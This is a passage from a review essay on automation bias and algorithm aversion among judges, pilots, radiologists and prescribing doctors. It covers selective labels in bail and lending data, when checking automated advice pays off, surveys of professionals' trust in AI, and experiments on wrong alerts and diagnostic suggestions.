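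D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty in his work on small loans. He could check the software's predictions where it was stricter than the loan officers, because the borrowers had received loans and either repaid or defaulted, but not where it was more lenient, because the officers had refused those loans. A randomised trial solves part of the problem. D'Amour explains that it can measure the difference in performance between people with and without the software's advice, but can only set limits on how well the software would do alone.

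*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a further complication with bail. A judge may set an amount that the defendant cannot raise, so whether an outcome is recorded depends partly on the defendant's money. Police data have a similar gap. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) considers software that predicts who is carrying contraband. The software can learn only from people whom officers chose to search, because nobody knows whether the others were carrying any.

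*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) mentions doctors who predict whether a comatose patient will recover when deciding about life support. If they withdraw support, their prediction that the patient would not recover can never be proved wrong. Existing statistical corrections do not help much here, because they assume that every kind of case has some chance of an observed outcome. The paper proposes filling the gap in the data with the experts' own judgement where they consistently agree, but the added data are only as reliable as that judgement.

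Selective labels, usually discussed as a problem for people who build or evaluate software, also affect the people who use it. A judge who releases someone despite a high score may later learn how things turned out, but a judge who detains someone because of a high score can't learn what that person would have done if released. The more consistently judges follow high scores, the less evidence they will get that any of those scores was wrong. In the flight tasks, by contrast, the gauges gave correct readings whatever the participant decided.

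### Values and private information

Whether an engine is on fire is a matter of fact, and the experimenters knew the answer. Pretrial detention also involves a prediction, but someone has to decide how much risk justifies locking up a person who has not been convicted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a risk of 20, 35 or 45 percent should count as high, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crimes. With a lower threshold, courts detain more people who would reoffend but also more who would not. They regard the choice of threshold as normative, so it cannot be settled by data alone. *Judging facts, judging norms* likewise describes courts as using factual predictions about reoffending to reach normative judgments about bail, sentencing and probation.

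Researchers can't assume that an override is a mistake. A student who followed a wrong instruction in Skitka's experiment had clearly made one, but a judge who accepts that a defendant's risk is 35 percent and releases him anyway has departed from the recommendation without disputing the prediction. If researchers count that as algorithm aversion, they are treating a disagreement about values as a failure to use good advice.

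Judges also have information that the software lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish the recorded facts that both use, such as age and criminal history, from relevant facts that only the judge sees, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. They add a third influence, noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue. A judge may struggle to tell useful private information from noise, since remorse and demeanour can look alike.

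Skitka's students had no such difficulty, because the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right. Private information will probably make professionals follow advice less than the students did, but whether their decisions improve depends on how good that information is. Private information also makes the decisions harder to evaluate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that missing outcomes are a more serious problem when the decision-maker whose choices caused them was acting on facts that are not in the records.

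### When checking is worth the trouble

Several of these differences affect whether it makes sense to check automated advice at all. Checking pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of checking.

In an invented example, a check catches 80 percent of errors, an uncaught error causes a loss of 500 units, and each check uses 1 unit. If the advice is wrong once in 1,000 times, an average check saves 0.001 × 0.8 × 500 = 0.4 units, which is less than it uses. The saving rises to 0.3 × 0.8 × 500 = 120 units if the advice is wrong three times in ten. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.0025, or one in 400.

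On these numbers, it is sensible for an operator to stop checking very reliable automation, but not for a judge to stop checking a modestly reliable risk score. The decision also depends on the size of the loss. With an error rate of one in 1,000, checking is worthwhile once the loss exceeds 1,250, and a plane crash is surely worse than that.

People do not necessarily follow this logic. In Skitka's experiments, the aid was silent or wrong on 12 of 100 events. With the other numbers unchanged, a check would have saved 48 on average, yet many students did not check. Judges with good reason to check might also fail to do so.

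A bigger problem is that the formula assumes a check can reveal the error. A pilot can compare a fire warning with the engine instruments, but a judge who rereads a high-scoring defendant's file finds the same age, charges and record that produced the score. If nothing in the file or the hearing distinguishes wrong scores from right ones, the judge has no chance of catching an error and checking has no benefit, however often the score is wrong.

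Checking can do more harm than good, because a judge may overturn scores that were right. Suppose the judge catches 80 percent of the wrong scores but also overturns 40 percent of the right ones, and each of those mistakes also counts as a harm of 500. With an error rate of 0.3, overturning right scores does 0.7 × 0.4 × 500 = 140 in harm, which is more than the 120 prevented by catching wrong ones. A judge cannot learn either percentage from experience, because no one observes what detained defendants would have done if released. Two judges who disagree about how much risk justifies detention will also disagree about which decisions were errors.

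### Time, blame and danger

Time pressure could increase reliance on automation in any profession. A systematic review of automation bias in clinical decision support by Goddard and colleagues, summarised in Ethical Psychology (2026), lists workload, task complexity and time constraint among the conditions that influence this bias. These conditions vary within professions as much as between them. A judge may have minutes for a bail hearing and weeks for a sentence, and a pilot whose destination airport has closed may have more time to think than a doctor in an emergency department.

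Accountability is more lopsided in court than in the simulator. Students who had to justify their overall performance made fewer errors, presumably because checking was the best way to avoid blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, newspapers can name the judge who released him, but nobody can show that a detained defendant would have been harmless. D'Amour describes a similar split in lending, where bad loans hurt the lender, while wrongful refusals hurt the applicant and leave no trace in the data. A judge under this pressure may find it safest to follow high scores, whether or not they are right.

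Simply telling people that they are responsible may do little. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with software, one group was reminded of its responsibility. On the first task, its members clicked slightly more than a control group on one level of the supporting information (32 times on average, against 27.5) but spent less time there (207 seconds, against 234). Both differences were much smaller than the variation between individuals within each group.

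Finally, pilots risk their own lives when they follow wrong advice, and judges and radiologists do not. Police officers sometimes do, for example when they approach a car without caution because a database showed no warning. Personal danger ought to make people more careful, but it cannot explain much about the aviation experiments, because nobody in a simulator was in danger. The officers of the Royal Majesty were also on board when they failed to check the ship's position and it ran aground.

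### Comparing tasks with a causal diagram

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a systematic way to compare an experiment with a real decision, using causal diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. The diagram contains the information the software uses, the information only the person has, the decision, the outcome people care about, and the substitute for that outcome that appears in the data. The table applies it to bail and to a laboratory task discussed in the paper, in which people estimate a number of jellybeans.

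| Part of the diagram | Counting jellybeans | Deciding bail |
|---|---|---|
| Information the software uses | The visible jellybeans | Age, charges, criminal record |
| Information only the person has | Very little | What the judge sees and hears in court |
| Decision | An estimate | Release or detention |
| Outcome people care about | The number of jellybeans | Whether the defendant would offend or abscond if released |
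| What the data record | The number of jellybeans | Rearrests and missed hearings among those released |
| Does the decision affect the outcome? | No | Yes |

The last row matters most. Guerdan and colleagues call an outcome "decision-dependent" when the decision can change it, and four statistical problems can then arise. The first is selective labels. The second is the intervention effect, as when a treatment prevents the illness a doctor predicted, so that a high-risk patient looks healthy in the records. The third is selection bias, which arises when past decisions favoured some groups and left others underrepresented in the data. The fourth is confounding, in which facts missing from the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. A fifth problem, measurement error, can affect any task. Rearrest, for example, is an imperfect measure of reoffending because police do not catch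 everyone who offends.

To judge whether a finding is likely to transfer, a researcher first asks whether the decision affects the outcome in the real setting, then which of the five problems are likely there, and finally whether the experiment used a similar task. In the jellybean study, Park and colleagues tested whether people guessed the number of jellybeans better when the algorithm's suggestion was delayed. A guess doesn't change the number of jellybeans. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that the result may transfer most readily to decisions with little measurement error, little private information and no intervention effects. A court that wanted to delay showing judges a risk score would therefore need better evidence than the jellybean study.

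Most of the research has the same limitation. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on decisions made with algorithmic help and found that 66 examined only how people combine the available information with the software's prediction. These studies assumed that the recorded outcome was the one that mattered and that person and software had the same information. None of the 72 manipulated intervention effects or showed how to tell justified scepticism about a badly targeted tool from algorithm aversion, a distinction that matters a great deal when a judge overrides a score.

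A study's method sometimes makes its findings more likely to carry over. In the best-known study of algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to act as admissions officers and predict how well business students would do. A school sees results only for the students it admits, just as a court sees outcomes only for the defendants it releases. Guerdan and colleagues therefore think the findings may carry over to loans, hiring and pretrial release.

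That conclusion needs some caution because the diagram deals mainly with outcomes and data. Guerdan and colleagues deliberately leave out users' training and workflow, and they do not cover tasks that unfold over time, so the diagram fits cockpit monitoring only loosely. Two tasks with identical diagrams might produce different behaviour if one takes ten seconds and the other a week. A judge and someone counting jellybeans might both be influenced by the first number they see, although their diagrams have little in common. A mismatch between diagrams is a good reason to ask for direct evidence, but it does not show that a finding will fail to transfer.

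### Where the comparison holds

Despite these differences, judges, nurses and pilots all have limited attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes complacency in medicine in terms that would also apply to pilots: people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift.

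Some medical work is also structured much like flying. Intensive-care staff watch vital signs for hours, rely on alarms, and have other tasks competing for their attention. Alberdi and colleagues discuss alarms for patients' vital signs and collision warnings for vehicles as examples of the same kind of system. The experiments with silent failures on automated meters are probably a better guide to intensive care than a study of radiologists reading one scan at a time.

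However, some of what pilots do resembles diagnosis. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied diversions, in which a crew cannot reach its destination and must choose another airport. The pilot weighs weather, runways, fuel, passengers and the airline's wishes, and most such decisions have no inherently right answer. For example, pilots disagreed about where to divert when a passenger has a heart attack over the Atlantic. Four pilots consulted while the researchers were planning this scenario wanted to divert to Faro or return to Tenerife, but 31 of the 32 pilots in the study chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI support.

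The 32 professional pilots each used one of four versions of a support system in a flight simulator. One version recommended airports, another only highlighted possible problems at each airport, a third did both, and the fourth displayed the information without AI. In the scenario designed to reveal overreliance, Hamburg airport had closed and the system recommended Hanover. Hanover was a plausible choice, but many other flights would be heading there too, and the system did not account for traffic. Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight without AI. Four of the eight with only highlights did the same, as did three of the eight with both.

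A doctor faces a similar problem when software suggests a plausible diagnosis but lacks access to a crucial part of the patient's history. The pilots were not short of time in this scenario, so haste cannot explain their choice. Time pressure did affect how they searched. In the medical emergency they tended to consider only the first airport on the list, whereas after the airport closure they mostly came up with their own options. Three pilots in the recommendation group set the system's suggestions aside and thought independently, and two of them were the only pilots in that group who thought of the traffic.

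Each group had only eight pilots, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimated sixfold increase in overreliance has a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a slight decrease to a 39-fold increase. Each pilot also worked alone, though they would normally fly with a colleague. The pilots' task resembles medical diagnosis only in part. Zhang and colleagues found that the pilots' main difficulty was gathering scattered information quickly, whereas they describe the main challenge in diagnosis as generating and evaluating several hypotheses.

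## Do legal and medical experts distrust automated advice at first?

Writers on medical AI often assume that users distrust it at first. In 2025, for example, Starke called "prevailing low user trust" a significant barrier to adopting AI in health care. Widespread initial distrust would also help to explain why Zerilli and colleagues prioritise curbing aversion. If doctors and judges do start out sceptical, they don't yet have the problem found in the aviation experiments.

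The evidence covers what professionals say about AI, how much a piece of advice changes their judgment when they first see it, and whether they want their hospital or court to adopt a tool. These can differ even for one person. A doctor might say in a survey that she distrusts diagnostic software, change her diagnosis when the software's differs from hers, and still oppose buying it because she worries about patients' data.

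People form initial trust in AI from assumptions and quick inferences based on limited information, according to *Acceptance, initial trust formation, and human biases in artificial intelligence*, which focuses on clinicians. A clinician using AI for the first time has to decide, without having seen it work, whether its recommendations are clinically relevant and apply to the case.

### What professionals say

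*Not someone, but something* (2025) cites a review in which more than 60 percent of clinicians hesitated to adopt AI systems because of gaps in transparency and data security. Hesitating to adopt a system does not necessarily mean distrusting its advice, since a clinician who worries about data security may still think the software's diagnoses are excellent.

Surveys of the legal profession also don't clearly show distrust. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede et al., 2025) cites a 2020 National Judicial College survey in which 65 percent of 369 judges called AI a useful tool for dealing with bias in decisions, though one that should never completely replace a judge's discretion. In a 2023 Thomson Reuters Institute survey of law firms, 82 percent of respondents thought ChatGPT and similar tools could readily be applied to legal work, but only 51 percent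 thought they should be. Many respondents evidently had objections other than doubts about whether the tools could do the work.

Kennedy and colleagues also asked police and legal professionals to explain why they did or did not trust advice about a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most of those who commented on an algorithm were moderately sceptical. Some wanted to know what data its developers had used, and others thought that no algorithm could predict something as irrational as a decision to commit a crime. The few who said they trusted it mostly said this was because algorithms are accurate.

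### How far advice moves them

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) is the best-known comparison of experts with lay people. In one of its experiments, about 200 people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw some advice and could then revise their estimate. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45 percent of the way towards it on average, compared with 30 percent for those who believed the same advice came from other people.

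Another of their experiments compared 301 lay people with 70 US national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their jobs. The professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than the lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. However, they were less open to advice from any source, so the result reflects how experts treat advice in general at least as much as how they regard algorithms.

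Kennedy and colleagues ran a similar test with 1,019 people who had worked in law or law enforcement. Each participant read short profiles of real defendants, estimated how likely each defendant was to commit another felony within two years, and then saw advice. The researchers attributed the same advice to an algorithm, to a judge with more than ten years' experience, or to a survey of 286 people like the participant. They measured how much participants relied on the advice using the fraction described in the first section.

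Participants gave about 6 percent more weight to the algorithm than to the judge, and about 12 percent more to the judge than to the survey. On a simpler measure, how close the final estimate was to the advice, the algorithm's lead over the judge was only about one point and not statistically significant. Participants' comments did not reliably predict their behaviour. One participant who complained of having no idea what the algorithm was calculating gave it slightly more weight than other sources, while another who wrote that "Algorithms are good" gave it no weight.

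In a second experiment, on warrants based on facial recognition, participants relied on algorithms more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. In a third, on sentencing, they gave about as much weight to an algorithm as to a judge, but relied most on prosecutors and experienced probation officers. Recommending a sentence was also the only one of the three tasks in which participants were unlikely to have encountered an algorithm before.

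These results are evidence against a general aversion to algorithms, but they show little about judges, who made up 2.8 percent of the sample, or about 29 people. None of the participants was deciding a real case, and the wording may have favored the algorithm. Participants read that computer scientists and criminal justice researchers had developed it from thousands of defendants' records, but they were told only the judge's years of experience.

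### How much weight advice deserves

Across all three sources in the first experiment, 79 percent of participants gave the advice less than half the weight in their final estimate. That sounds like stubbornness, but an expert may have good reason to discount advice. Suppose that a person's own estimates are typically off by *s*, that the advice is typically off by *a*, and that the two sets of errors are unrelated and don't lean in either direction. The most accurate combination then gives the advice a weight of

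s² / (s² + a²).

If the advice is typically off by 10 points, a novice who is typically off by 20 should give it a weight of 0.8. A professional who is as accurate as the advice should give it 0.5, and an expert who is typically off by only 5 should give it 0.2. The expert would then move a quarter as far toward the advice as the novice, even with no aversion to automated advice.

Kennedy and colleagues changed the label on identical advice, which shows whether people hold the advice's source against it. Showing that people use too little of the advice requires knowing how accurate they are without it. An earlier study by Dressel and Farid suggests an answer for predicting reoffending, since online volunteers reading similar profiles were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument. A professional who did no better than those volunteers should have moved their estimate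 roughly halfway towards that of an equally good instrument. By this standard, many participants probably gave too little weight to the algorithm, but they made the same mistake with human advice.

### Radiologists' ratings and their diagnoses

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) varied the labelled source of diagnostic advice given to doctors. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the doctors believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

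Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it carried the AI label. Among the other doctors, the gap was about a fifth of a point and not statistically significant. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the specialists showed algorithm aversion, which goes a little beyond their data. The difference between the two gaps is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it is unclear whether radiologists marked down AI-labelled advice more than their less specialised colleagues did.

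The lower ratings did not carry over into the diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues found that the label made no significant difference to how much correct advice helped radiologists or how much wrong advice harmed them. Both effects would have been smaller for AI-labelled advice if radiologists had relied on it less. In both groups, wrong advice led to many wrong diagnoses whatever its label. The researchers suggest that the gap in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that doctors may have given the ratings they thought were expected.

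The experiment could not measure how far the advice changed any one doctor's conclusion, because the advice arrived together with the X-ray and nobody recorded what each doctor would have concluded alone. This also differs from ordinary practice, where doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague's opinion.

Even the lower ratings may not be a stable finding. In a later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors rated AI-labelled advice higher than human-labelled advice. All the advice in that experiment was correct, which may have raised the AI's ratings, but the human-labelled advice had the same advantage.

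### Expecting more of machines than of people

Laboratory research has often found that people trust automation at first. In experiments published in 2003, Mary Dzindolet and several co-authors had students search photographs for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Human factors researchers explain this with a "perfect automation schema", in which people expect machines to be nearly perfect. An error therefore damages their trust in a machine more than their trust in a human, whose mistakes they expect and forgive.

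In these experiments, too, what people said did not match what they did. In an earlier set, from 2002, students said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but during the task they were more likely to neglect an automated aid. Kennedy's legal professionals voiced doubts about the algorithm but then used its advice. Questionnaires alone would have given the wrong impression of both groups.

More recent work casts doubt on the schema. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2023), Rieger, Kugler and colleagues gave online participants a simulated X-ray task with support that they believed came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then contained errors, then was perfect again. Participants trusted the human expert most, the AI next and the novice least. Trust fell after errors and later recovered, but participants were no more forgiving of humans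 than of the AI.

That ranking helps reconcile the two literatures, because whether people expect more of a machine than of a human depends on which human they have in mind. A student searching photographs for soldiers has no special skill and may picture an equally unskilled human helper. A radiologist thinks of another radiologist, and a judge thinks of an experienced judge or probation officer. The radiologist and the judge could think as highly of the machine as the student does and still rank it below the human they have in mind.

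Under the formula above, professionals' own skill also gives them less reason to move towards any advice, and the forecasters in the 2019 study moved less towards advice of every kind. Many professionals have also used earlier products. A doctor who has spent years dismissing useless alerts may be disappointed in a new diagnostic tool before she tries it, so her "initial" trust in it already reflects another system's errors. If so, the laboratory finding that trust starts high and then drops could be correct, and surveys of professionals would mostly measure trust after the drop.

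### Stakes, domains and training

In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) tested whether trust depends on what the automation is for. The question matters because the most common system in a review of 127 studies of trust in automation was a combat identification aid. The 146 participants were cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, university students and adults aged about 70. Each read 16 short stories about everyday devices and rated, from 1 to 7, how much the person in the story should trust the device.

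Students' trust ratings averaged 4.0 for health devices and 5.0 for transport devices. The gap was much wider among older adults, at 3.8 against 6.3. Pak and colleagues attribute the low health ratings partly to the serious consequences of errors, but high stakes alone can't explain the gap, because transport failures can also kill. Familiarity doesn't explain it well either, since the transport stories involved fairly novel equipment such as blind-spot alerts.

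The cadets' trust ratings depended less on the domain than on what the device did. They gave health devices that only supplied information, such as a blood glucose meter, an average of 6.2, and those that acted by themselves, such as an insulin pump, 2.7. Decision support in a hospital leaves the decision to the doctor, so the cadets' low trust in automatic medical devices may not apply to it.

No doctors or lawyers took part, and the stories were about patients and consumers. Each story told the reader whether the device had worked, so the ratings don't strictly measure initial trust. The ratings do show that an average level of trust in automation across all domains and users would describe few people well.

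Professional training could change how people treat advice in ways that trust ratings don't measure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

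The two groups reported almost the same overall trust in AI, 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. But the public tended to agree that AI is more accurate than people, while cadets on balance disagreed. Cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI (6.5 percent) as for a human analyst (6.1 percent). They responded more to how well tested the adviser was, switching in 8.5 percent of cases when it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. The cadets in Pak's study, by contrast, gave reliable and unreliable devices similar ratings. The results may differ because Kahn's cadets were doing a military task and choosing an answer, whereas Pak's were rating stories about household technology.

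In the easier trials where the AI gave advice, right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials where the AI was wrong, and adjusting for other differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, and call this algorithm aversion. The figures probably overstate it. Each cadet had five easier trials, and four in nine trials came with AI advice, so the whole group had about 524 easier trials with advice. The percentages are based on 516 trials, nearly all of them, so they seem to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start, received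 correct advice and changed nothing would then count as averse. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

The comparison between the groups has other weaknesses. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Members of the public also got 52 percent of the practice trials right, barely better than guessing between two options, while cadets got 77 percent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The groups still differed in how often they followed wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the study can't show that West Point's training caused the difference.

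### Have language models changed the starting point?

Kennedy and colleagues finished collecting their data in November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Use of AI in medicine and law has grown quickly since then. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of US physicians who used some form of AI at work rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024. The American Bar Association found that the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11 to 30 percent over the same period.

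These figures suggest that most doctors are willing to use AI for some tasks, but they are weak evidence about decision support. The physicians mainly used AI for paperwork, such as visit notes and discharge instructions, and only about 12 percent used it to help with diagnosis. A doctor may reasonably trust software to draft a letter but not to predict the risk of sepsis, because she can check only the letter against her memory of the appointment.

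People usually choose to ask a language model for advice, whereas a judge receives a risk score in the file whether or not she wants one. Gaube and colleagues point to research in which people often discounted advice when they could choose whether to use it, and they suggest that giving doctors AI advice only on request might reduce overreliance. Experience of asking a chatbot for help is therefore an uncertain guide to how professionals will treat advice they did not ask for.

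The word "AI" adds to the confusion because it covers very different tools. Trust may depend on the type of task and the domain, and Guidi, Reina and colleagues point out that researchers know less about how such factors combine than about single factors such as transparency. A doctor who answers a survey question about "AI" while thinking of a chatbot's invented references reveals little about her view of mammogram software. In interviews before their experiments, Kennedy and colleagues found that most legal professionals did not realise that tools they often used were algorithms or AI, so some people who say they distrust AI may rely on it regularly.

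Distrust poorly describes how these professions now first respond to automated advice. Many of their members voice caution, but in the experiments they gave it about as much weight as a human expert's advice, or slightly more. The evidence is weakest for judges, because the largest experiment included so few of them and the survey of 369 judges predates the spread of language models. Researchers could fill this gap by surveying judges about one tool used for one decision, such as a bail-hearing score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court dates, and asking how accurate they believe it is.

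### Why trust might be low, and when it should be

Some professionals do resist automated advice, and what would change their minds depends on the reason. One reason is professional identity. Some of Kennedy's participants defended their own judgment by citing their years in the job, and a lawyer with almost 40 years' experience was just as dismissive of a judge's advice, saying a current judge had been "in diapers" when he passed the bar. Better software is unlikely to persuade someone who objects to being advised at all. *Clearing the Fog*, a review of the ethics of AI-based medical devices, reports a related concern that such devices may erode trust if doctors lack autonomy or control over them.

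Liability affects whether experts use a tool more than whether they believe in it. A doctor who thinks a tool is accurate may still avoid it if she would have to defend herself in court after following wrong advice, or after overriding advice that proved right. Courts can also encourage use. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed the use of a risk assessment tool in sentencing although the developer kept its method secret. Many lawyers criticised the decision for its effect on defendants' rights, but Kennedy and colleagues cite an argument that such endorsements signal to judges that the tools are reliable.

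Other professionals hold back because they have information the tool lacks, such as what a defendant said at the hearing. That is a reason to depart from the advice in particular cases, but it shouldn't reduce their trust in the advice in other cases. Experience with poor tools, however, lowers trust in automated advice generally. Learning from a bad product is reasonable, but the lesson may not apply to the next one, and a doctor who has stopped looking at recommendations won't find out when they improve.

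The remaining reason is that the doubt may be correct. A hospital may know how a product performed on another hospital's patients but not on its own. According to *Clearing the Fog*, interviewees in one study said that whether AI seems reliable and trustworthy depends on validating its results over time. An expert interviewed for *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications* said that doctors would trust imaging algorithms much more if developers could be open about where the algorithms would fail. Withholding trust until that evidence arrives is ordinary professional caution, and researchers should count it as an error only if the tool turns out to deserve more trust.

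Raising trust is not worth much as a goal in itself. When Dzindolet and her co-authors explained to students why an automated aid might make mistakes, the students trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

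## Do clinicians rely on automated advice too much or too little?

In *Automation bias* (2011), a review of several fields that concentrated on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt provided the first systematic evidence that automation bias occurs in medicine. They observed that decision support improved overall performance in most studies, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it can introduce. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), includes a version of the review and gives the detailed figures.

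Four controlled experiments were similar enough to pool. Three tested how clinicians read electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity, and one tested how well nurses spotted errors in medication orders. Participants given wrong advice made the wrong decision in 54 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent for participants without it. In the pooled results, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by an estimated 26 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11 to 44 percent. But since participants without the advice were wrong in 42 percent of cases, most of the people who agreed with wrong advice would probably have made the same mistake alone.

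Goddard regards "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, as the clearest measure of automation bias. Across four studies, this happened in 6 to 11 percent of cases. In the same studies, advice usually did more good than harm. In one of them, clinicians changed 7 percent of their answers from right to wrong, but the share of correct answers rose from 29 to 50 percent.

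Those percentages understate how persuasive wrong advice is, because they include cases where the advice was right or the clinician was already wrong. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 British general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 scenarios, first alone and then after seeing advice that was right 70 percent of the time. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one 27 times, which is 5 percent of all 520 cases but 17 percent of the 156 cases with wrong advice. The doctors' first answers were right about half the time. If that was also true in the 156 cases, wrong advice led the doctors to abandon about a third of their right answers in those cases.

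In roughly 180 cases, doctors started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice. They corrected 68 of these answers and left about six in ten uncorrected. Overall accuracy rose from 50 to 58 percent, so the advice helped, but the doctors relied too little on good advice and too much on bad advice. Of the 95 switches into or out of a correct answer, 28 percent went from right to wrong. We would expect about the same from doctors who could not tell good advice from bad, since 30 percent of the advice was wrong. Very few of the doctors Goddard invited took part, so the 26 who did may not be typical.

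### Alerts in electronic prescribing

Prescribing software commonly gives advice through alerts that appear when a doctor orders a medicine that may harm the patient. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested how 120 Australian medical students in their final two years of training responded to such alerts. Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients, each with a list of requested medicines that included one clearly dangerous for that patient.

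Three of the nine scenarios had correct alerts, three had incorrect ones and three had none. In each scenario with incorrect alerts, the software did not warn about the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one, so the student could make both an omission error and a commission error.

| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to catch the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
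| Withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students missed nearly half of the dangerous prescriptions when they worked without the alerts, so they had good reason to depend on the alerts. They could also easily check them against a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check and believe the reference if the two disagreed. Most students still withheld the safe medicine after a false alarm.

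Whether such alerts do more good than harm depends on how often they fail. With both rows of the table added together, correct alerts prevented about 43 errors per 100 scenarios, while incorrect alerts caused about 86. If both kinds of error count equally, the system is worth having as long as it fails in fewer than a third of scenarios, and real systems should easily stay below that. But this calculation assumes that students would treat more reliable alerts the same way. If they checked less as the alerts improved, as operators did in some of the monitoring experiments, each remaining failure would cause more errors.

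Some students also relied on the alerts too little. They overrode correct alerts in 8.3 percent of scenarios and prescribed the dangerous medicine, sometimes because the patient already took it regularly.

Lyell and colleagues warn that their experiment can't show how common automation bias is in hospitals. No real patient was at risk, and only seven of the students had received any training in electronic prescribing. About half the alerts were false, although the researchers had described them as highly accurate. Experienced prescribers would presumably have caught more of the dangerous medicines without help, and so depended less on the software.

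### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Radiologists are trained to do the same task as the software, so they should be harder to mislead. In an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

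Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong.

The AI was simulated. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. A high error rate could bias the result in either direction. It gives radiologists more chances to notice that the system is unreliable, but they had just learned to trust it from a run of ten correct suggestions.

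The percentages compare radiologists' accuracy on mammograms with correct AI suggestions to their accuracy on mammograms with wrong ones, not their accuracy with and without AI. They therefore don't show that AI cut inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 80 to 20 percent. Without suggestions, their accuracy could have been below 80 percent, and some of the 12 images may have been harder than average.

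*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared several ways of showing AI predictions to physicians with giving them no AI. Physicians were much less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, but their accuracy on those cases was almost as low without AI, so the cases may simply have been difficult for everyone. Difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the drop that Dratsch and colleagues found, because it was 60 percentage points, but how much of it the AI's suggestions caused remains uncertain.

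### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better reader

Experiments that plant wrong advice are designed to find overreliance. To test whether clinicians rely too little on good advice, researchers need a system that performs better than the clinicians. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays with or without an AI model's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The model used only the image to estimate the probability of each of several abnormalities. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers took the averaged judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

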